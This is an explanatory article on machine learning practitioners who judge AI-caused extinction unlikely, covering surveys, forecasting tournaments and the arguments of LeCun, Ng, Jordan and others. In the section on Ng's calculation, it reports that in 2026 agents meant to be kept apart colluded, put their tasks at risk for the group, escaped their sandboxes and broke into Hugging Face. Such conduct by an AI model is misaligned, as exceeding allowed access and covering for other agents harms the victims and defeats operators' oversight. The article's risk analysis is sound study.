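# Machine learning practitioners who judge AI extinction unlikely, and why

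## What is a low extinction estimate, and low compared with what?

AI researchers disagree widely about whether AI could one day kill every human. Some put the chance above one in ten within a decade. Others, including several of the most prominent figures in machine learning, think the chance is tiny, and many of them cite their years of building such systems as the reason. A practitioner is someone who builds, trains, evaluates or deploys machine learning systems, in a university or a company. An extinction estimate is a probability, stated or implied, that AI causes human extinction, usually by some date such as 2100. In conversation people mostly call this p(doom), for "probability of doom", but they do not all mean the same outcome or the same date.

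### From training to deployment

A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, engineers instead start with a mathematical function that has an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. They give it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the result is a trained model. Nobody wrote the rules for its behaviour, and working out from the parameters why it behaves as it does is a research field of its own.

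A language model learns this way from text. It is trained to predict the next word (strictly the next token, which may be part of a word), and because the original text always contains the right answer, developers can use a large share of everything people have put online. They then train the model further, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Much of the practical work on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, happens at this later stage. Reasoning models, prominent since late 2024, go through one more round of training. Developers set problems whose answers a computer can check, in mathematics or programming, and reward the model when the long chain of intermediate steps it writes ends in a correct result.

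Developers make an agent by connecting a model to tools in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as a line of code or a click on a web page. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next command. A run can last hundreds of steps with nobody watching each one. Agents give a concrete meaning to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in a way the operators cannot promptly stop.

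Deployment is the step from a working model to real use, and deployment friction is everything that slows it: integration with older systems, testing, law, cost and habit. During deployment, engineers also see the failures that shape many of their opinions. For example, a model may read a hospital's X-rays well until the hospital buys a new scanner, whose images differ from the training data. This difference is called a distribution shift, and a system that tests well but fails after such a small change is called brittle. Other failures come from the long tail, the many rare situations that each hardly appear in the training data but together cause many of the problems. Language models have added jaggedness, which means performing at expert level on some tasks while failing at easier ones.

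### Which outcome, and by when

In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post to attack the number, but a few lines later gave the estimate's end date as 2030 instead of 2036. This is a small error, but the chance that something has happened by a given date can only rise as the date moves later, so an estimate means little without its date.

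The outcome being forecast matters at least as much. Extinction means that nobody, or almost nobody, is left. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose any real say over their future for good. Forecasters also ask about large catastrophes, typically the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which would leave billions alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the answers vary widely by outcome. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by the same year, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone can therefore think deadly AI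 accidents more likely than not and still have an extinction estimate close to zero.

### What published researchers answered in 2023

The most quoted figure in this debate, a 5% chance, comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at six leading AI venues. Roughly 15% of the about 20,000 people contacted took part. The journal version dates from October 2025, but the answers are two years older.

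Each participant met the subject twice. Everyone got a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants also got one of three direct questions about extinction, at random. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) set out the exact wordings, which come to this:

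| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists, turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

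The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. The mean is the ordinary average, which a minority with very high answers pulls up. On the general question, one participant in ten gave 25% or more. Both statistics are correct, but a writer can make the field look worried by citing only the 16% mean, or calm by citing only the 5% median.

None of the four rows is an estimate of extinction alone. The three direct questions combine extinction with disempowerment, and the general question mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who thinks AI might well disempower people but is very unlikely to exterminate them could consistently answer 5% to these questions and 0.5% to one about extinction alone.

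In the table, the median for extinction through losing control of AI is twice the median in the row above it, which covers extinction from AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Different people answered the two versions, so wording or chance must explain the gap. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for estimates this rough. They also mention a much larger effect in a related study, where college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' quantitative training might weaken the effect.

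Some researchers refused to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of them, and he objected to its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The worry is that people already alarmed about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies, reasonably, that the invitation did not mention risk, and that participants who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

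Seniority made little difference to the answers. Of the published authors Grace and colleagues asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research, yet the median author still gave an estimate of 5%.

### What forecasters answered in 2022

A year earlier, from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a slower exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their strong records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Their records show that they are well calibrated on these questions, meaning that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. The participants worked in teams through four stages, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money both for accuracy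 and for persuading others.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the median answers on AI. Extinction here includes a fall in the world population to below 5,000, but not disempowerment.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| The same: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
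| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 3% estimate comes from only 29 AI experts, and Grace and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%. These experts were also not a random sample of the profession. About 42% of the tournament's experts across all subjects had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays a great deal of attention to risks of this kind, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The superforecasters' 0.38% is a more reliable measure of what superforecasters think, but nobody has yet been able to check their calibration over decades.

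The institute could not yet check long-range forecasts against outcomes, so it rewarded them by reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict the other participants' answers and earn more the closer they come. The people who did best at this gave lower risks. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth and 0.24% among the top AI experts, a group of five. Superforecasters had an advantage because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, so the result may show that members of a close-knit group know each other's views.

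After the tournament, the institute also asked for forecasts that assumed artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts' from 2% to 6%. Some of the optimism therefore came from doubt that such AI would arrive in time. Most of the gap between the groups remained even when both assumed it would arrive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

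Both sets of numbers are dated. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the survey closed a year before reasoning models became prominent. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts' respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. Fourteen months later, they gave it an even chance by 2047, but their median extinction estimates had not changed. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon", but the 2023 answers are still the ones in circulation.

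The newest comparable figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Extinction is a much stricter outcome, so these figures are closer to upper limits on extinction risk than to estimates of it. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in another new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can hold that view about policy with almost any extinction estimate.

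### Where "low" begins

Here, a low estimate means a probability of roughly 1% or less this century, or a flat statement that the danger is not real. This cutoff is a convention. It is below the 3% given by the tournament's AI experts and the 5% given by the surveyed authors, but the typical superforecaster's estimate counts as low. The category also covers a wide range of views. For example, estimates of 1% and one in a million differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the people who hold them might want quite different policies.

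By this measure, low estimates are a minority position among published researchers, but not a rare one. On the first of the direct questions in 2023, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles was 19 percentage points. The median was 5% and people tend to give round numbers, so the quartiles were most probably 1% and 20%, which would put about a quarter of respondents at 1% or below. General optimism about AI is much more common. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

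The practitioners who publicly argue for a low estimate are an even smaller group, and their distinct line of argument starts from the experience of building and running these systems. Some are capability sceptics, who think AI able to overpower humanity will not exist soon, or will never exist. They may doubt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. Or they may think intelligence is situated, meaning it depends on a body, tools, culture and environment, so a better "brain" alone gains little. Others are controllability optimists, who expect ordinary engineering to keep even very capable AI under human control. Many people hold both views.

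Sceptics who have never built an AI system are a different group from sceptical practitioners. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the concerned side consisted entirely of domain experts and gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical side, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Generalists tend to start from a reference class, a set of past cases that supplies an initial estimate, and few past predictions of the end of the world had much merit. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the arguments for low numbers included the logistical difficulty of killing everyone, the millions of people who live in very remote places, and the likelihood that humans would defend themselves. These may be good arguments, but making them doesn't require experience training models. Severin Field's 2025 survey examined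 a separate question, why experts disagree with one another.

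## Which practitioners say the risk is low, and what exactly do they say?

Most of the newest statements respond to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he posted on X that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A day later the post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He also wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, supported him by posting his own estimate of more than 10%. Over the next five weeks Yann LeCun, Michael I. Jordan and Andrew Ng, three of the best-known people in machine learning, said publicly that this kind of talk belongs to science fiction.

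They were responding to Coxon's warning, which had a deadline about four years away, and this limits what we can infer from their answers. Someone who dismisses the warning may mean that nothing of the kind will happen by 2030, or that it will never happen, and interviewers rarely asked which. None of the three gave a probability in these interviews.

### LeCun and Jordan

LeCun developed convolutional neural networks, image-recognition systems that banks used in the 1990s to read handwritten cheques. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about AI, but LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he is not worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the article's headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has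 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, comes from a separate remark about that year's incidents with rogue agents, above all the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. LeCun blames those incidents on badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained the agents.

He gave fuller reasons on 12 October at a panel on industrial AI in Seoul, which 박 (2026) covered for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He also said progress comes gradually and in several fields at once, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take over. He added that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

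Only the last two of these reasons apply to the future. The weakness of present systems would no longer be reassuring once better ones existed, and LeCun wants to build them. At the same event he called for a new kind of AI that understands its surroundings and can predict what to do next in situations it never trained on. His exception for software is also large, since hacking is a software skill. The jet comparison depends on somebody setting the standards and keeping to them. LeCun therefore states his conclusion without conditions even though part of his support for it is conditional.

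Jordan, a professor emeritus at Berkeley who now works at the French research institute Inria, did much to connect machine learning with statistics. Ng was one of his doctoral students. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper Libération published on 4 October, Cerf (2026) suggested that Jordan found the concept of superintelligence absurd. Jordan corrected this to "a science-fiction term". He doesn't object to people discussing it on the side, but thinks it is very harmful as the main way a society talks about AI.

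Jordan's reason is that he finds no step of Hinton's argument credible. As Jordan summarizes it, the argument is that researchers have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce this in silicon, and can then copy the result as often as they like. The copies pool what they learn, growth becomes exponential, and superintelligence follows. Jordan's dismissal is too strong for the copying step. A trained model is a file of numbers, companies run thousands of identical copies of one every day, and training on many machines at once already works by pooling what each has learned. His objection is stronger against the steps about the brain and exponential growth, which are much more open to doubt.

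Jordan also makes the argument from experience more bluntly than anyone else in this group. He says many of the worried young people at AI companies "aren't really engineers" and have never worked where disciplined teams develop real products for real people. He adds that Hinton has never founded a company that offers such services. This description of the worried side is selective, because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI and Hinton worked at Google for a decade. Jordan treats Bengio as a different case because Bengio does practical work on safety.

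### Ng, and the one number

Ng teaches at Stanford, co-founded the online teaching company Coursera and helped start Google Brain, Google's deep learning project. He has written about extinction more often than the others, and his position has changed little over three years.

Ng was hesitant at first. In June 2023, a week after Hinton, Bengio and others signed a statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, he wrote in a letter in his newsletter, *Existential Risk?* (2023), that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction. But he respected some of the signatories and promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who saw the danger. In the same letter he cited Chris Manning, a Stanford researcher on language processing, for the view that a large, quiet majority in the field builds useful software and believes the risks can be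 mitigated. The survey that Grace and colleagues ran that October supports Manning on the field's general optimism, but less clearly on extinction.

By Halloween 2023, Ng had decided that AI "isn't likely to cause human extinction", as he wrote in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in The Batch. That December, after speaking with many prominent people who were worried about the risk, he told a US Senate forum that he could see no plausible path to extinction. His Halloween 2024 letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, was mostly about why informed people might exaggerate the risk, including their commercial motives.

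In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Andrew Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In his most recent direct statement, on The Economist's podcast Inside Tech on 13 October, he said that AI poses no significant existential risk and that efforts to prevent one are unnecessary, according to RT's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026). He called the escaped agents an engineering problem and compared AI to commercial aviation, which became safer as engineers learned from each fault.

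The Senate forum also produced a number. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* he proposed that people who fear a catastrophe should list the steps that lead to it, estimate each one and multiply. His example covers the next 100 years and has three steps. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%. The other leading systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%. The rogue system gains the means to kill every human, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1%. Together:

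0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million

That is about 38,000 times lower than the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100. Journalists still quote it, usually without Ng's caveats. Constantin, for example, reports it simply as Ng's odds of extinction. Ng called the calculation a hypothetical illustration of the method, not a definitive answer, and said some of its assumptions were debatable. But he added that he believed the risk of this scenario to be "vanishingly small".

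Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, which makes the second and third figures hard to defend. A system able to go rogue without its developers noticing would probably also be good at hiding from other systems, and those trained by similar methods might well have gone wrong too. If the last two steps had chances of 30% and 10%, the result would be about one in 33,000, some 300 times Ng's figure.

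The estimate would still be low, because if the first figure stays at 0.1%, the total cannot be higher, whatever the other figures are. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the chance of any leading system adopting such a goal over a century is less than one in a thousand. Ng supports this claim by arguing that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. He also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that existing AI is very good at avoiding accidental harm.

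The behavior of AI agents in 2026 is some evidence against relying on this. *Halloween 2026* (2026), in Ng's own newsletter The Batch, describes the July break-in at length. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help the group, and about 700 broke into Hugging Face. The agents plausibly "knew" that breaking into a company is illegal, in that they would have said so if asked, but this did not stop them. The episode is also weaker evidence against Ng's second step, because the agents helped one another where he expects AI systems to raise the alarm. It is weaker because the agents all belonged to one company and ran in a single test, while he was thinking of rival systems. His first step also requires AI that sets out to hurt people, which none of these agents did.

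Ng does not deny that agents escape, only that escapes like this one are early signs of a catastrophe. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act does not separate the two as Ng does, since one recital lists major accidents and cyberattacks together with unintended loss of control and models that copy themselves.

### Milder and older statements

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has studied abstraction in machines since she and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles made from strings of letters. In a 2023 public debate in Toronto, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI research does not pose an existential threat. She said that talk of such a threat distracts from present harms like misinformation and bias.

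Her tone was softer in March 2026, when she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that science fiction has primed everyone to take extreme scenarios "more seriously than we should perhaps". She does not think language models yet have the internal models of the world needed to handle novel situations, and she dislikes people calling them devious or scheming, especially when politicians base policy on such descriptions. But she also said that the polarised forecasts show how uncertain things are, and she worries about people handing control to systems they trust too much. Because she said "perhaps" and acknowledged this uncertainty, it would be wrong to list her among those who put the risk near zero. The interview also predates the summer's agent incidents.

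Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton, evaluate AI more than they build it, and have helped create benchmarks for agents. They set out their view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and may become superintelligent, which they find in both hopeful and gloomy forecasts. On this view, asking for the probability that "the AI" exterminates humanity already assumes most of the picture they dispute.

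Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot. In a 2014 essay called *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*, he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real advances in one part of AI with progress towards a machine that has a will of its own. The essay is older than any of today's language models, so it is poor evidence of what he would say about the AI agents of 2026. Since 2018 he has published predictions about technology with dates attached, and he scores them every year.

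### Borderline cases

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who co-founded a machine learning company, which Uber bought in 2016. He is probably the best-known critic of language models. His position is narrower than the denial of danger that people often attribute to him. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published two days after Coxon's resignation, rejects the idea that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or soon. He also thinks superintelligence does not exist yet, though it presumably will one day.

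Marcus's main objection is that he has never seen a careful explanation of how even a hostile superintelligent machine would kill every human. This argument, close to the one the superforecasters made, is about war and human resilience and draws little on experience with machine learning. Marcus is also suspicious of technical authority on this question, writing that there is less reason to think that people at AI companies have broad expertise about how the world works. He means the people who predict doom, but the same doubt applies to engineers who predict safety because their own systems keep failing.

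Marcus does think AI is already causing harm, and that a decade of extinction talk has helped a few companies grow rich and dangerously powerful.

François Chollet, Andrej Karpathy and Nathan Lambert are borderline cases because the views they are known for concern the speed of progress rather than extinction. Chollet created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks, and the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can handle problems unlike those it has seen. He argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led computer vision for Tesla's Autopilot, said in October 2025 that agents able to work like a human employee were about a decade away. Lambert, who has trained open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in 2025 that various constraints would keep AI-assisted research from causing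 runaway progress.

None of these arguments includes an extinction estimate, and one can't be inferred from them, because a person can expect slow progress and still expect a bad outcome. Karpathy came close to this position in the same interview, when he said he expected people to gradually lose control and understanding of what AI systems were doing.

### The positions side by side

The table uses four labels. "Denies the risk" means the person says flatly that the risk is not real or not worth any worry. "Calls it very small" means the person allows for some probability. "Rejects the question" means the person objects to the picture of AI behind it, and "doubts only the speed" means the statement concerns how fast AI will improve. Some placements are debatable. For instance, Ng's 2026 remarks sound like a denial, but he has never withdrawn the calculation in which he allowed for a tiny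 risk.

| Person | Date of statement | Strength of the claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 1 and 12 October 2026 | Denies the risk | Present AI is too limited, progress is gradual, and good design keeps it safe |
| Michael I. Jordan | 4 October 2026 | Rejects the question | Superintelligence is science fiction, and the argument for it fails at each step |
| Andrew Ng | 13 October 2026; calculation from December 2023 | Calls it very small | No plausible path to extinction; engineers fix faults as they find them |
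| Rodney Brooks | 2014 | Denies the risk for the next few hundred years | Advances in one part of AI are far from a machine with a will of its own |
| Melanie Mitchell | March 2026 | Rejects the question, tentatively | Science fiction inflates the extreme scenarios; language models lack models of the world |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | April 2025 | Rejects the question | AI is a technology like electricity, and treating it as a separate species is a mistake |
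| Gary Marcus (borderline) | 10 September 2026 | Denies the risk by 2030 | Nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone |
| François Chollet (borderline) | 2017 | Doubts only the speed | An intelligence explosion is implausible |
| Andrej Karpathy (borderline) | October 2025 | Doubts only the speed | Agents that work like employees are about a decade away |
| Nathan Lambert (borderline) | 2025 | Doubts only the speed | Brakes on research prevent runaway progress |

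## Why do many practitioners refuse to give a number?

Ng's one in ten million is the only worked-out probability among the positions above, and he called it hypothetical. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), LeCun says that any guess is a wild one, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison gives a probability only when combined with an estimate of the chance of nuclear holocaust. Someone who puts that chance at 10% this century could take "a lot less" to mean 1%, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would take it to mean a far smaller number.

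Some people who worry about AI extinction distrust the numbers too. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", although his own estimate is 10% to 20%. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, yet she told Fortune (2026) only that the chance is "not zero". Refusing to give a number is therefore weak evidence about whether someone thinks the risk is high or low.

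### Three possible grounds for a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor made the most detailed case for refusing to give a number in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments relying on extinction forecasts, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. Their example of such a restriction is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm everyone who benefits from open models. They do not object to academics making these forecasts or companies using them privately. They think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

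One basis for a probability is past frequency. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and the result might vary by 20% depending on the data they use. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They admit that AI extinction differs from other forecasts only in degree, since no reference class is ever clearly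 correct. But here the choice of class nearly determines the estimate, because most species that ever lived are extinct, while no technology has yet wiped out humanity.

Forecasters can estimate a probability without past cases if they have a reliable model of the process. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of forecasts that assume human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions far shakier than the asteroid ones, and even a correct arrival date wouldn't show whether people could control the AI. Ng's multiplication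 resembles such a model, but all three of its inputs are his own judgements.

Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities based on judgement alone "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the 2022 forecasting tournament, where participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' graph. The participants' written reasons included the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no special knowledge in such reasoning. The spread means that many of the estimates must be badly wrong, but it does not show which ones, so it is not an argument for a low estimate.

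### Why a good record does not help much

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that past accuracy is little reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate of a very unlikely event. Forecaster F always knows the true chance of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. They calculate that, if the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, F would need about a trillion.

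These totals are so large because F and G forecast different events, so luck in the events they get outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those are for events with a true chance below 1%, where F and G disagree. G's forecasts imply that ten of these events will happen, but on average five do.

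Nobody can collect a thousand events that resemble AI extinction to test a forecaster on. Testing someone on a thousand other rare events would be laborious but possible. However, skill at forecasting storms or elections may not carry over to AI extinction. The lack of comparable events also undermines very low estimates. If a forecaster says one in ten million and the truth is one in ten thousand, thousands of comparable cases would usually pass before the event first happened and revealed the error, so no track record could support Ng's figure.

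Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing estimates are too high, because people often go into AI believing it will change the world, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment in safety circles. They also argue that scoring rules push unsure forecasters towards higher estimates, since the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong. This second argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%, which is the average over their own uncertainty and not an exaggeration.

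They leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, and say the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That is a reasonable rule about who has to justify a law, but it isn't a reason to believe the risk is small.

### Vague scenarios and unprovable negatives

Ng objects to the scenarios behind the numbers. In 2023 he sought out people who feared extinction and asked how it could happen. Some described a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon. Others thought AI might drive humans extinct without noticing, as humans have done to other species. In his Halloween letter in The Batch that year, he called these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and said they amount to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove AI won't drive humans extinct, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't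 lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

Ng is right that such a proof is impossible, but nobody needs one to call something unlikely, and he gave the Senate forum a probability about five weeks later. Vagueness doesn't make a scenario improbable. "Someone uses AI to make a disease that kills everyone" covers every detailed version of that scenario, so it is at least as likely as any one of them. Ng's calculation covers only the route in which a leading AI system goes rogue, and every other route would add to the total. He told the forum that other scenarios needed similar estimates, and wanted agencies such as the US Department of Energy to estimate the odds. So he objects more to careless numbers than to giving a number at all.

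A vague warning is hard to test because nobody knows what evidence to look for. Ng offered a more testable claim when he argued that well-funded drug companies should be able to use AI to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists with few resources can use it to create dangerous organisms. People on both sides could watch for those cures. They might come too late to serve as a warning, though, because cures have to pass clinical trials and weapons don't.

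### What a policy choice implies

People who decline to give a probability still have views about what to do. *Munk AI debate*, a response to the Toronto debate with LeCun and Mitchell, puts extinction risk above 10% over the next fifty years. It argues that whether the subject deserves attention depends on whether the risk is closer to that figure or to "1-in-a-gazillion", so nobody can dismiss the subject without taking some view of the odds.

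Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would destroy something of value *V*. A policy that costs a fraction *c* of *V* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk has an expected benefit of *r* × *p* × *V* and a cost of *c* × *V*. The *V* cancels, so the policy is worth having if *p* is greater than *c*/*r*. If it costs 0.1% of *V* and removes 10% of the risk, the threshold is 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. Anyone who opposes that policy because its expected costs exceed its expected benefits is therefore committed to a risk below 1%, even if they never give a number.

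| Cost of the policy (*c*) | Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Opposing it implies a risk below (*c*/*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

The bound is only informative for policies that are cheap and effective. A person who thinks the risk is 5% can consistently oppose a policy that is expensive or would hardly work. The result also depends on what counts as at stake. If it is the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive, 0.1% is equivalent to eight million lives, and only a very expensive policy would cost that much. If it includes everyone who might ever be born, the same cost is a far smaller fraction and the threshold falls towards zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell justifies believing in God, and they don't think governments should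 reason this way.

They also avoid the bound by arguing that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which makes *r* negative, so no value of *p* justifies the policy. But that is itself a confident judgement about an unprecedented future. A reader made this objection in the comments below their essay, arguing that if the uncertainty is so deep, it should also weaken the claim that restrictions would backfire.

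Forecasters also write down rough numbers because words hide disagreement. Ibrahim's "not zero" would fit both Ng's estimate and Hinton's. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve the word for estimates about a thousand times lower. Their point is that people read the same number in wildly different ways, but without the number nobody would have noticed that Khan and they meant different things by optimism. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, adds that every AI policy is a bet on the future anyway. She thinks the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

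The best answer to this is that a government does not always need a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor want measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Ng's proposals to fund government research on risk scenarios and require more transparency from the largest platforms could qualify. This approach works less well for decisions like a long pause in AI development, which might be justified at a risk of 10% but not at 0.01%. A government that accepts only measures that would be worthwhile at negligible risk is acting as if the risk were negligible.

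### What refusals do to surveys

A survey's median describes the people who answered, and a refusal is a missing answer, not an estimate of zero. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, leaves out 214 people who did not answer its forecasting questions. Some may have been busy, and others may have thought the questions unanswerable.

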